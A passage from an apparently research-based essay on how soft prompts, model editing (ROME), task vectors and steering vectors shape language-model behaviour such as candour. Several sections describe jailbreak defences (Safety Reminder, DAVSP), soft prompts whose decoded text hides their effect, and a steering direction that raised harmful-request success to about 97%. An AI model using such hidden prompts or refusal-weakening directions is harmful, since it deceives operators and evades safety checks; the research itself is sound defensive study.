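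In the second target, each sequence came from one of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%. After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the probability of another head is about 76%. The pretrained network allows for every possible bias, so it would predict 58%. Adding a prefix of flips does not help, because flips are evidence for one range of biases and cannot narrow the possibilities to two separate values. For example, a prefix of three heads and three tails would lower the prediction to 56%.

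Soft prompts improved predictions for the pair of coins but never made them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning made them optimal, as did LoRA on the transformer. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory strictly covers only prompts of real tokens, so the evidence that soft prompts have the same limit is experimental.

They also tuned soft prompts for untrained transformers, which then predicted coin flips nearly as well as possible. The predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in tuning. The pretrained network with its soft prompt for the single coin stayed accurate well beyond 50 flips.

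On this account, candour looks easy to produce with a prompt, because pretraining text contains many frank advisers for the prompt to point to. It is harder to say what counts as a mixture or a new task for a large language model. The coin networks could not be given the instruction "the coin is one of these two". A language model has been trained on many texts that state conditional rules, so it may treat "be blunt with experts and gentle with beginners" as one familiar task. Still, changing the weights in the coin experiment produced a behaviour that none of the tested prompts could, so the claim that any route can install the same behaviour can be false for a given model.

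### A soft prompt that interrupts an unsafe reply

Developers have used learned inputs to make models safer. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language models that comply with a harmful request sometimes warn against it or refuse later in the same reply. Their tendency to refuse seemed to be intact but to take effect late.

Their soft prompt has only four vectors, and the system inserts it in the middle of a reply. It works as follows:

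1. The model writes 16 tokens.
2. A small classifier examines the model's activations and estimates the probability that the reply is harmful.
3. If the estimate exceeds 0.9, the system appends the four vectors to the text so far. Otherwise it does nothing.
4. The model continues writing, and the check repeats after another 16 tokens.

The researchers trained the vectors by placing them after the start of replies that had begun badly and rewarding a refusal from that point on. They also placed them inside good replies to harmless requests and rewarded the original continuation, so that the vectors would not cause refusals everywhere. A third part of the objective made it easier for the classifier to tell the two cases apart by their activations.

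The table compares this method with a text prompt that another system selects for each request, and with an ordinary soft prompt at the start of the input. General ability is a benchmark score out of 100, and higher is better. All other figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model and defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | Same, with manipulated images | General ability | Harmless requests refused |
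|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 76.1 | 94.2 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Text prompt | 50.6 | 91.9 | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| Soft prompt at the start | 3.9 | 61.8 | 35.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety Reminder | 3.2 | 3.6 | 31.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 19.9 | 95.4 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Text prompt | 5.6 | 19.7 | 48.5 | 26.2 |
| Soft prompt at the start | 0.2 | 53.0 | 31.3 | 17.4 |
| Safety Reminder | 0.7 | 7.9 | 55.8 | 4.6 |

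The two soft prompts do about equally well on ordinary harmful requests. On manipulated images, which were absent from the training data, the soft prompt at the start fails more than half the time. It also nearly halves Qwen2-VL's general ability, which Tang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. The Safety Reminder avoids most of that damage because it is absent from most harmless conversations.

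With 8 or 16 vectors, more harmful requests succeeded than with 4, and the model's general ability declined. The checks slow the model's writing by about 10%. Tang and colleagues did not test the method against optimized text attacks, and they acknowledge that the classifier's threshold may be hard to choose in practice.

A developer could try the same design for candour. If the classifier flagged a reply to the lottery player that began "What an exciting idea!", the system could insert a soft prompt trained to make the rest of the reply address the idea's flaw. The chatbot's candour would then depend on the soft prompt, the classifier and the program that inserts the vectors, as well as on weights that already make a frank answer possible. Disabling the classifier would remove the protection even if the soft prompt were unchanged.

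### A trained border around an image

In a vision-language model, a picture reaches the language model as a series of vectors, so it can serve as a kind of soft prompt, limited to vectors the vision network can produce from pixels. Researchers have tuned images to reproduce the effect of a text instruction on a model's replies. Goldwaser and colleagues' weight patches reproduced a picture's effect as exactly as a text prompt's, and they would apply to these tuned images too.

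Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, protect a model by shrinking the user's picture slightly and surrounding it with a border 30 pixels wide. They optimize the border's colours beforehand, keeping the model frozen. Earlier defences added a pattern to the picture itself, and the pattern had to be faint to avoid spoiling the content. The border doesn't cover the content, so its pixels can take any colour. On a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, the size that LLaVA-1.5 processes, the border covers about a third of the area and contains roughly 110,000 adjustable numbers.

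The training target is unusual as well. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction $v$ that indicates harm in the way one computes a steering vector, from a middle layer's activations on 470 harmful and 470 harmless requests. For a request whose last token has activations $h$, the score is $s=v\cdot h$. Training adjusts the border to reduce

$$\max(0,\ \mu_+-s)\ \text{ for harmful requests,}\qquad \max(0,\ s-\mu_-)\ \text{ for harmless ones}$$

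Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average scores of the two original groups. Training therefore adjusts the border so that the model internally represents harmful requests more clearly as harmful. A smaller term in the objective rewards the correct reply.

The border is always used with a written safety prompt, so the fair comparison is with that prompt alone. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model resisted. The last column gives its score for understanding harmless pictures.

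| Model and defence | Requests like those in training | Unfamiliar requests | Picture understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 65.5 | 43.0 | 1818 |
| Written prompt | 82.0 | 44.2 | 1538 |
| Written prompt and border | 98.7 | 84.2 | 1602 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 62.8 | 73.6 | 2288 |
| Written prompt | 96.4 | 96.8 | 2096 |
| Written prompt and border | 99.1 | 99.2 | 2146 |

The written prompt hardly helped LLaVA resist unfamiliar requests, but the border raised its resistance by 40 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues trained a border to produce the right replies without using the harm direction, resistance to the unfamiliar requests reached only 67.0%. For Qwen2-VL, the written prompt accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

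Zhang and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that the border transfers well between models. On the unfamiliar requests, the border trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B raised the resistance of three other models from 96.8% to 98.0%, from 67.4% to 70.4% and from 99.4% to 100%, compared with the written prompt alone. These gains are at most 3 points, compared with 40 points on the model it was trained for. A pattern of pixels seems to depend heavily on one model's weights, unlike an English sentence, which is useful to any model that follows English instructions.

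### Whether anyone can read a learned prompt

An operator can check a written system prompt by reading it. A soft prompt can be converted to text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding matches it best, but *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the text can have nothing to do with what the prompt does.

They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. An extra term in the objective kept each vector close to the embedding of a word in a chosen text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences, one of them a line of computer code. On four of the tasks, averaged over the texts, the decoded prompts overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%, and accuracy stayed within about 2% of that achieved with an unrestricted soft prompt of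 the same length. On the fifth, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, the overlap was 86% and accuracy dropped by 2.3%.

Prompts that decoded to a correct description of the task lost about as much accuracy, compared with unrestricted prompts, as those that decoded to irrelevant text. The loss was smaller in larger models. On film reviews, it shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

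A toy vocabulary shows why this is possible. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and we decode a vector to the token with which it has the larger overlap. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(5,-40)$ and $(300,299)$ all decode to the first token, although the model may respond to them very differently. Infinitely many vectors decode to each token, and the model's later layers can turn small differences between them into large differences in output.

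A soft prompt that decodes to "tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" could still make a chatbot flatter its users. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a vendor could reassure customers with a harmless decoded text while the prompt made the model discriminate against a minority. Operators who accept a soft prompt from someone else have to judge it by how the model behaves with it.

They may also be able to use the model itself to interpret the prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces InSPEcT, a method that does this instead of decoding the vectors one at a time. It first runs the model on the soft prompt and records the activations. It then runs the model on a list of short task descriptions that ends in a row of placeholder tokens, and replaces the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones.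 The model continues the list with a description of its own.

Llama 2 described a prompt trained on film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every category in the task. Descriptions were generally clearer for longer prompts and for prompts that gave higher accuracy, and were often uninformative early in training.

The method also revealed flaws in a prompt. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. Certain words in this dataset tend to appear with certain answers, so a model can score well by relying on those words. When the researchers asked which features the prompt relied on, the responses included some of them. In those cases, the model's predictions leaned towards the answer that the word usually accompanied, but otherwise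 they showed no such bias on average.

This answers part of the problem, because a soft prompt can be meaningless as a string of tokens and still produce activations that the model can describe in words. But Ramati and colleagues trained their prompts in the ordinary way, so they did not show that InSPEcT would accurately describe a prompt designed to decode to something else. All their tasks were also classification tasks with a short list of labels. Candour has no such list, and a description like "give advice" would not mention that the advice should be candid.

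Prompts can also be trained to be readable. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) set two requirements in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*. A prompt is faithful if its decoded text has the same effect as the prompt, and scrutable if a person can make sense of that text. They ensured faithfulness by training prompts made only of real tokens. To encourage scrutability, they rewarded text to which a language model assigned high probability, assuming that such text is easier for people to read.

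On film reviews, the best five-word prompt trained without a reward for readability was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with an accuracy of 81%. With a small readability reward, training produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", with an accuracy of 71%. Some longer prompts repeated words like "Manager", which made them easy for a language model to predict but meaningless to a reader. The models were small ones from the GPT-2 family, and a better measure of readability might give better results. Still, a prompt made entirely of English words can work fairly well without an operator being able to tell what it is for.

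## What model editing shows about where a behaviour is stored

An operator may not be able to read a learned prompt, but can remove it because they know which vectors to delete. If training has put candour into the weights instead, it could depend on any of billions of numbers. Model editing, a small and targeted change to weights, seems to offer a way to narrow the search. But if editing one matrix changes the model's candour, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the candour is stored there, because "where is it stored?" can mean several things.

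### Three senses of location

Someone who asks where a behaviour is located may want to know:

- which components hold the information behind it,
- which component produces it on a particular input, or
- where a change succeeds in altering it.

These questions can have different answers even in a tiny program. Suppose a chatbot has three layers that pass along a running total, and it warns the user if the final total is at least 1. Layer 1 adds 1 if the plan involves a lottery. Layer 2 does the same, but only if the total is still 0. Layer 3 adds nothing.

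When the lottery player writes, layer 1 raises the total to 1, layer 2 adds nothing, and he gets his warning. Both layers hold the rule about lotteries, but only layer 1 produced this warning. If a developer erases the rule in layer 1, the warning still appears, because layer 2 adds the missing 1. If the developer instead makes layer 3 subtract 1 for lotteries, the warning stops, although layer 3 held no rule about lotteries and contributed nothing to the original reply.

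### Tracing a fact through the layers

Most of the evidence from real models concerns facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that produce a factual answer. It compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenters record all the activations.
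2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer.

The effect of that vector is the probability it recovers for the correct answer $o$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

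Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the sentence.

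### The ROME edit

Causal tracing tests activations, so Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the weights of those MLPs store the facts. ROME rewrites one fact in one layer. It treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the MLP's hidden vector at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the product of $W$ and that vector.

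Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps. The editor finds the key $k_*$ by averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the name. Gradient descent then finds a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" probable without much changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, the editor looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that links the two while disturbing other memories as little as possible:

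$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of everything else in the memory. If the original $W$ was already the least-squares solution for these, then $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. The constraint adds one term, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, gives

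$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

If $C$ were the identity matrix, this formula would match the exact patch for one token. The matrix $C$, which the editor estimates from Wikipedia text, reduces the change along directions that other keys use heavily. For example, if $k_*$ is $(1,1)$ and the other keys lie mostly along the first axis, $C$ might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exact patch would then apply half of the change to an unrelated key $(1,0)$, while ROME would apply a tenth.

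Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in all but a few cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. After one edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's text credited him with the first vaccine but did not describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a doctor.

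An edit of this kind works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Two successors to ROME are MEMIT, which spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit, which does more to protect other knowledge. AlphaEdit has done poorly, though, in tests of how deeply it implants a new belief.

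### Editing where the fact is not

ROME worked best at the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation, but they had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J gets right. If tracing locates a particular fact at layer 17, editing that layer ought to work especially well for that fact.

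Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Once the edited layer was known, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. The link was strongest in a task built to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer even with noise added to the name.

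A ceiling effect is unlikely to fully explain this result, which also held for other measures of success, another dataset and another model. It may contribute, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer may override what several others contribute, as layer 3 did in the toy chatbot. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact. The difficulty is that later layers depend on what earlier ones pass to them, and the two papers cite conflicting evidence on how much damage swapping a transformer's layers does. The second explanation is that tracing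 shows which vectors carry a fact during a calculation, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the answer.

Later work has mostly supported this separation, though tracing remains useful for finding the rough region. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location using three wordings of the sentence and got layers 16, 12 and 20. These are in roughly the same region of the model, but the result is too imprecise for choosing a single layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, and edits there worked well. The best layers for editing only partly matched the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them out.

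They also found that editing the same location in both kinds of model did not guarantee the same result. Edits with a single-token answer worked in both, but those with longer answers failed far more often in the diffusion models. The editing method had optimized the change for a completely masked answer, whereas a diffusion model passes through partly completed answers as it writes. Including those intermediate states in the optimization corrected much of the problem. A candid warning is much longer than the name of a city, so an edit for candour would also have to keep working throughout the reply.

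An edit can be easier to locate than the original fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's change to identify the edited layer. That layer need not be where the fact was stored before the edit.

### Truthfulness at randomly chosen places

Conduct may be easier or harder to locate than facts. The closest test to candour concerns truthfulness. An earlier method trained a classifier on the output of each of a model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. Steering the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers made the model's answers more truthful. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated this with Alpaca-7B. With the original steering vectors, steering the selected heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the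 selected heads.

Those steering vectors were averages, however, not the best possible edits, so Wang and Veitch trained a rank-1 LoRA correction to prefer true answers over false ones and restricted its effect to chosen heads. The trained edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as at all the heads, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads was enough to match the edit to all the heads, and none of the five had an especially accurate classifier.

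The selected heads kept a small advantage when the test measured the probabilities the model assigned to given true and false answers, rather than the answers it wrote. They may therefore matter more for distinguishing true answers from false ones than for writing answers. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit shows only that editing at that location can work. To monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, a developer would need evidence that the behaviour cannot change without involving them, but this experiment found that it can.

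It also remains unclear when a localized edit is worth making. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of supervisors correcting AI agents to look for the computations behind the agents' failures. Across five model families, no low-compute measurement taken before training predicted whether a localized edit would beat imitation training. The result could differ even between two training seeds of the same model.

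### Small edits to ethical behaviour

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied ROME and similar methods to moral choices. They edited what the model would do in a scenario, rather than a fact about a subject. In one scenario, a student discusses a group project and can either credit the others or exaggerate his own part. Other tests edited the model's moral judgement of an action. Methods that change weights usually produced the intended choice or judgement, and did so more reliably than a simple instruction in the prompt. They could make the model's conduct either better or worse.

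Huang and colleagues' definition of a perfect edit requires the model's answers to everything outside the edited scenario to stay the same. But a single one of their edits could shift the model's accuracy on moral questions across many other scenarios, even though it changed the weights in only a small part of the model. Judgements about justice and virtue moved most, and judgements about duties least. These tests don't show whether the edit changed something that many moral judgements share, or mainly altered how the model answers questions of this type.

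Ordinary tests would not have revealed the shift, because the edited versions of Llama-3-8B scored within 1.2 percentage points of the original on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A developer who edits a chatbot to warn about lottery tickets would therefore have to check its other moral judgements directly.

### Adding and subtracting character traits

Weight arithmetic makes no attempt to find a location first. *Editing models with task arithmetic* proposed fine-tuning a model on a task, subtracting the original weights from the new ones, and treating the difference as a vector that one can add to or subtract from a model. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, did this for personality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues that expressed a high or low level of each of five standard traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. For a trait $p$, the vector and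 the adjusted model are

$$\phi_p = \theta_p - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\phi_p$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2 steadily strengthened the trait, and the correlation between $\alpha$ and the score on a personality questionnaire was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. Vectors made from English dialogues also worked in Korean and Chinese versions of the model, so they contain more than English phrases.

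The vectors partly overlapped, though. When Sun and colleagues added vectors for all five traits at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.58, and a method that randomly deletes part of each vector raised it only to 0.65. The cosine similarity between the ten vectors was above 0.3, even though five of them represented the opposites of the other five.

Subtracting vectors showed the same problem. Subtracting the vector for high extraversion lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as expected. Subtracting the vector for a low level of a trait should have raised that trait's score. Sun and colleagues write that it did, but the scores they report fell for all five traits. The altered models also began adding disclaimers that they were AIs without feelings.

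This would follow if the vector for a high level of a trait were $c+t$ and the vector for a low level were $c-t$, where $t$ is the trait and $c$ is a shared part that makes the model chat like a person. Subtracting the low-level vector gives $t-c$, which adds the trait but removes the shared part. If $c$ and $t$ are at right angles, a cosine similarity above 0.3 means that $c$ is at least 1.36 times as long as $t$. Most of what fine-tuning changed would then be something other than the trait. A "candour vector" might likewise consist largely of a general advisory tone, and subtracting it could remove that tone as well as make the chatbot evasive.

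### Layers that separate one character from another

Another way to look for values is to find where in a model different characters become distinguishable. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three models statements that did or did not fit each of 14 personas, including a utilitarian, a political conservative and an agreeable person. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each statement, reduced the vectors to a few main dimensions, and measured how well the fitting and non-fitting statements separated at each layer.

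Separation was greatest in the final third of the 32 layers. In Llama 3, the distance between the groups for the personality traits rose from about 0.4 near the start to more than 27 at the end. Part of this increase may only reflect longer vectors, since every layer adds to the residual stream. But a score that does not depend on length also rose, from 0.50 to 0.79 for agreeableness. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that their fine-tuned models differed more from the original in deeper layers.

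Cintas and colleagues searched the last layer's 4,096-entry vector for the entries that best marked each persona. The five ethical outlooks shared 719 entries, or 17.55% of the vector, and each had at most 57 of its own. The four political personas shared 386, and each had between 84 and 227 of its own. It would therefore be harder to intervene on one ethical outlook without affecting the others than to do the same with a political view.

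Cintas and colleagues measured where a persona is readable in the activations, but a difference that arises at layer 10 can remain in the residual stream and grow until layer 31. Their results therefore don't show that models store facts in the middle layers and values near the end. They did not alter the activation entries they found, so nobody knows whether those entries affect what the model writes. The models were also processing statements written by another model, not giving advice of their own.

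### Building a location in

If a trained model's values are not stored in a convenient place, a developer could try to put them in one during training. Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which data, so that chosen knowledge collects in a dedicated part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as a way to remove dangerous capabilities.

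*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes the largest test so far. Before pretraining, the researchers add a small module of extra neurons to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology. On virology text, the model predicts the next token using both its general weights and the virology module, but training updates the module more often and sometimes freezes the general weights entirely. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with any combination of modules. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

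In a test on four sensitive subjects, using a model with 800 million weights, deleting modules removed knowledge of a subject nearly as well as never training on it, and barely hurt performance on general text. Fine-tuning could not easily bring the knowledge back. It did so more easily after an unlearning method was applied to a trained model, which suggests that this method had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. LoRA corrections added to a model trained on filtered data did about as well in the main tests, but interfered with one another when several were active.

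Not all of the data needs a label. When half of it had none, Roland and colleagues kept all modules active for the unlabelled text, and the relevant module learned far more from that text than the other modules did. Deleting that module removed more knowledge than filtering did, because filtering treated the unlabelled virology text as general text and kept it. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

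All of this isolates knowledge of a subject. Isolating candour in the same way would require four more conditions. Developers would have to be able to label at least some of the text that teaches it, even though frank advice turns up in discussions of every subject. The general weights would have to learn little candour from the rest of the text, because otherwise a prompt could bring it out even after the module was deleted. The module would have to affect conduct without holding the competence behind it, since a chatbot without the module should still be able to recognize a flaw in a plan. Finally, the separation would have to survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning of such models as an open problem.

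Successfully confining a behaviour to one module would also create a risk. A virology module is useful because someone can switch it off. If a chatbot's candour were stored in one removable module, a developer would know exactly what to protect, but so would an attacker who wanted to delete it.

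## Whether prompts, training and steering produce the same internal state

Even in a model with no module for candour, the five routes could produce the same internal state, since each normally changes the reply by changing the residual stream. If all five changed it in the same way at some layer, that shared state would be the best candidate for the location of the chatbot's candour. A developer could then monitor candour there, whichever route had produced it.

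Prompts, training and steering might produce the same internal state in a model, an idea we can call the convergence hypothesis. Matching behaviour does not guarantee matching internal states, so researchers have to compare how each method changes the model's activations.

### Extracting and testing a steering vector

Most of these comparisons use steering vectors. If $\bar h(r)$ is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens of reply $r$, and $C$ and $E$ are the sets of candid and evasive replies, the steering vector for candour is

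$$v=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{r\in C}\bar h(r)-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r\in E}\bar h(r)$$

Suppose two candid replies have the averages $(4,1)$ and $(6,1)$, and two evasive ones have $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The group means are $(5,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so their difference $v$ is $(4,-1)$. With many replies on different subjects, most of what is specific to lotteries or climbing routes cancels out, but any other difference between the groups remains. If the candid replies are also longer, for example, $v$ partly represents length.

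To test the vector, the developer steers the model with it on new questions, at several layers and strengths (multiples of the vector). A judge, usually another language model, scores the answers for the trait and for coherence. The test is needed because a direction can separate two groups of activations without affecting what the model writes. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, extracted vectors for 50 behaviours from Llama-3.1-8B and found practically no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered.

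### Ten values with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison for values. It uses the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, achievement, security and power. Qwen2.5-7B answered messages from a collection of 26,334 that people had sent to chatbots, once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt that set one of the values as a priority. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. Each condition then gave one steering vector per value. We call the vector from the empty system prompt the trained vector and the other the prompted vector.

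The two vectors for the same value had a positive cosine similarity. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so even a modest overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of the overlap may come from the judge. GPT-4o-mini labelled both sets of replies, so both vectors partly reflect what it counts as expressing a value.

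To find out whether the overlap does all the work, Han and colleagues removed it. From the prompted vector $p$ they subtracted the part that lies along the trained vector $t$:

$$p_{\perp}=p-\frac{p\cdot t}{t\cdot t}\,t$$

They did the same for $t$ with the roles reversed, and steered the model with all four vectors. In one test the model filled in a questionnaire on a six-point scale. In the other it answered in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the increase averaged across ten values and five languages, although all the vectors came from English text.

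| Vector added | Questionnaire | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Trained, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

After the subtraction, the trained vector kept 27% of its effect on the questionnaire, and the prompted vector kept 73%. The subtraction alone cannot explain this difference, because it shortens both vectors by the same proportion at any given layer. The prompted vector must contain something else that raises questionnaire scores. In written answers, both vectors kept about half their effect. The second column is the better guide to candour, because a chatbot that advises people writes its answers.

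Han and colleagues also looked for MLP neurons that contribute to the vectors. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they could check whether that vector points along what $p$ and $t$ share or along what distinguishes them. They found neurons of both kinds, and amplifying those aligned with the shared direction often strengthened a value the most. The calculation produces a "shared" axis for any two vectors, so the axis alone doesn't show that $p$ and $t$ have much in common. The relationships among the ten shared axes are better evidence. Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a circle, with benevolence next to universalism and opposite achievement. Unlike the axes of difference, the shared axes roughly reproduced that circle.

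### What the prompt adds

For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the trained vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Because values as different as power and benevolence share this direction, it is unlikely to represent either one. The researchers suggest that it represents compliance with instructions in general.

The researchers tested this with harmful requests accompanied by system prompts that encouraged the model to comply. Adding the common direction raised the success rate on one benchmark from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. As the researchers note, this result alone could mean that the direction weakens refusal. But the direction also made the models better at following instructions about gender in translations, where there is nothing to refuse. It hardly helped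 with strict formatting that seemed beyond the models' abilities.

Part of this finding may follow from how the researchers extracted the vectors. All the prompted replies had a value prompt, including those that did not express the value, so the difference between the two groups partly reflects whether the model followed the prompt. The compliance is still real, and it suggests that a chatbot with "tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" in its system prompt is candid partly because it follows instructions. A user could exploit the same tendency to make it less candid by instructing it to be encouraging.

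Neurons specific to the trained vector for achievement responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even when the text did not name that value. Neurons specific to prompted vectors responded more to keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. Steering with the trained vectors also produced somewhat more varied replies.

A summary of *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* for general readers concludes that training and prompting "are not simple substitutes". The experiment supports this for these models, but the comparison did not include a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be benevolent. The trained vector captures what differs when the model's ordinary replies happen to express benevolence, and deliberately training for a value might produce a different vector.

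### Examples as evidence and steering as a change in the odds

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that prompts and steering act on a common quantity. Like Genewein and colleagues' account of prompt tuning, theirs relies on Bayes' rule. A model starts with some odds of behaving like a given persona, say a narcissist. Examples of narcissistic answers in the context count as evidence for the persona, while steering changes the starting odds. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the steering strength, then

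$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+am+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The researchers fit the constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's behaviour. The exponent is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

If $b=-4$, $a=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability without any intervention is about 2%. Four examples add 2 to the log odds, which raises the probability to 12%, and steering with $m=2$ does the same. Both together raise it to 50%. Because the effects add in log odds, two small interventions can together produce a large change in behaviour.

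The formula makes three predictions. The probability should follow an S-shaped curve as $N^{1-\alpha}$ grows, and another as the steering strength grows. It should also be possible to calculate how many examples make the persona more likely than not at a given strength:

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example above, that takes 16 examples without steering and 4 with it.

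Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples. The model answered yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement, and the five personas included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

These predictions are impressive, but they hold only within a limited range of steering strengths, for two-way choices and for averages over many questions. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The results also provide little evidence about where in the model the examples and the steering act. If one layer added 2 to the final log odds because of the examples and a different layer added 2 because of the steering, the effects would combine in the same way. The formula describes how the two influences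 add up in the output, which they could do without sharing an internal state.

### How closely steering can copy a prompt

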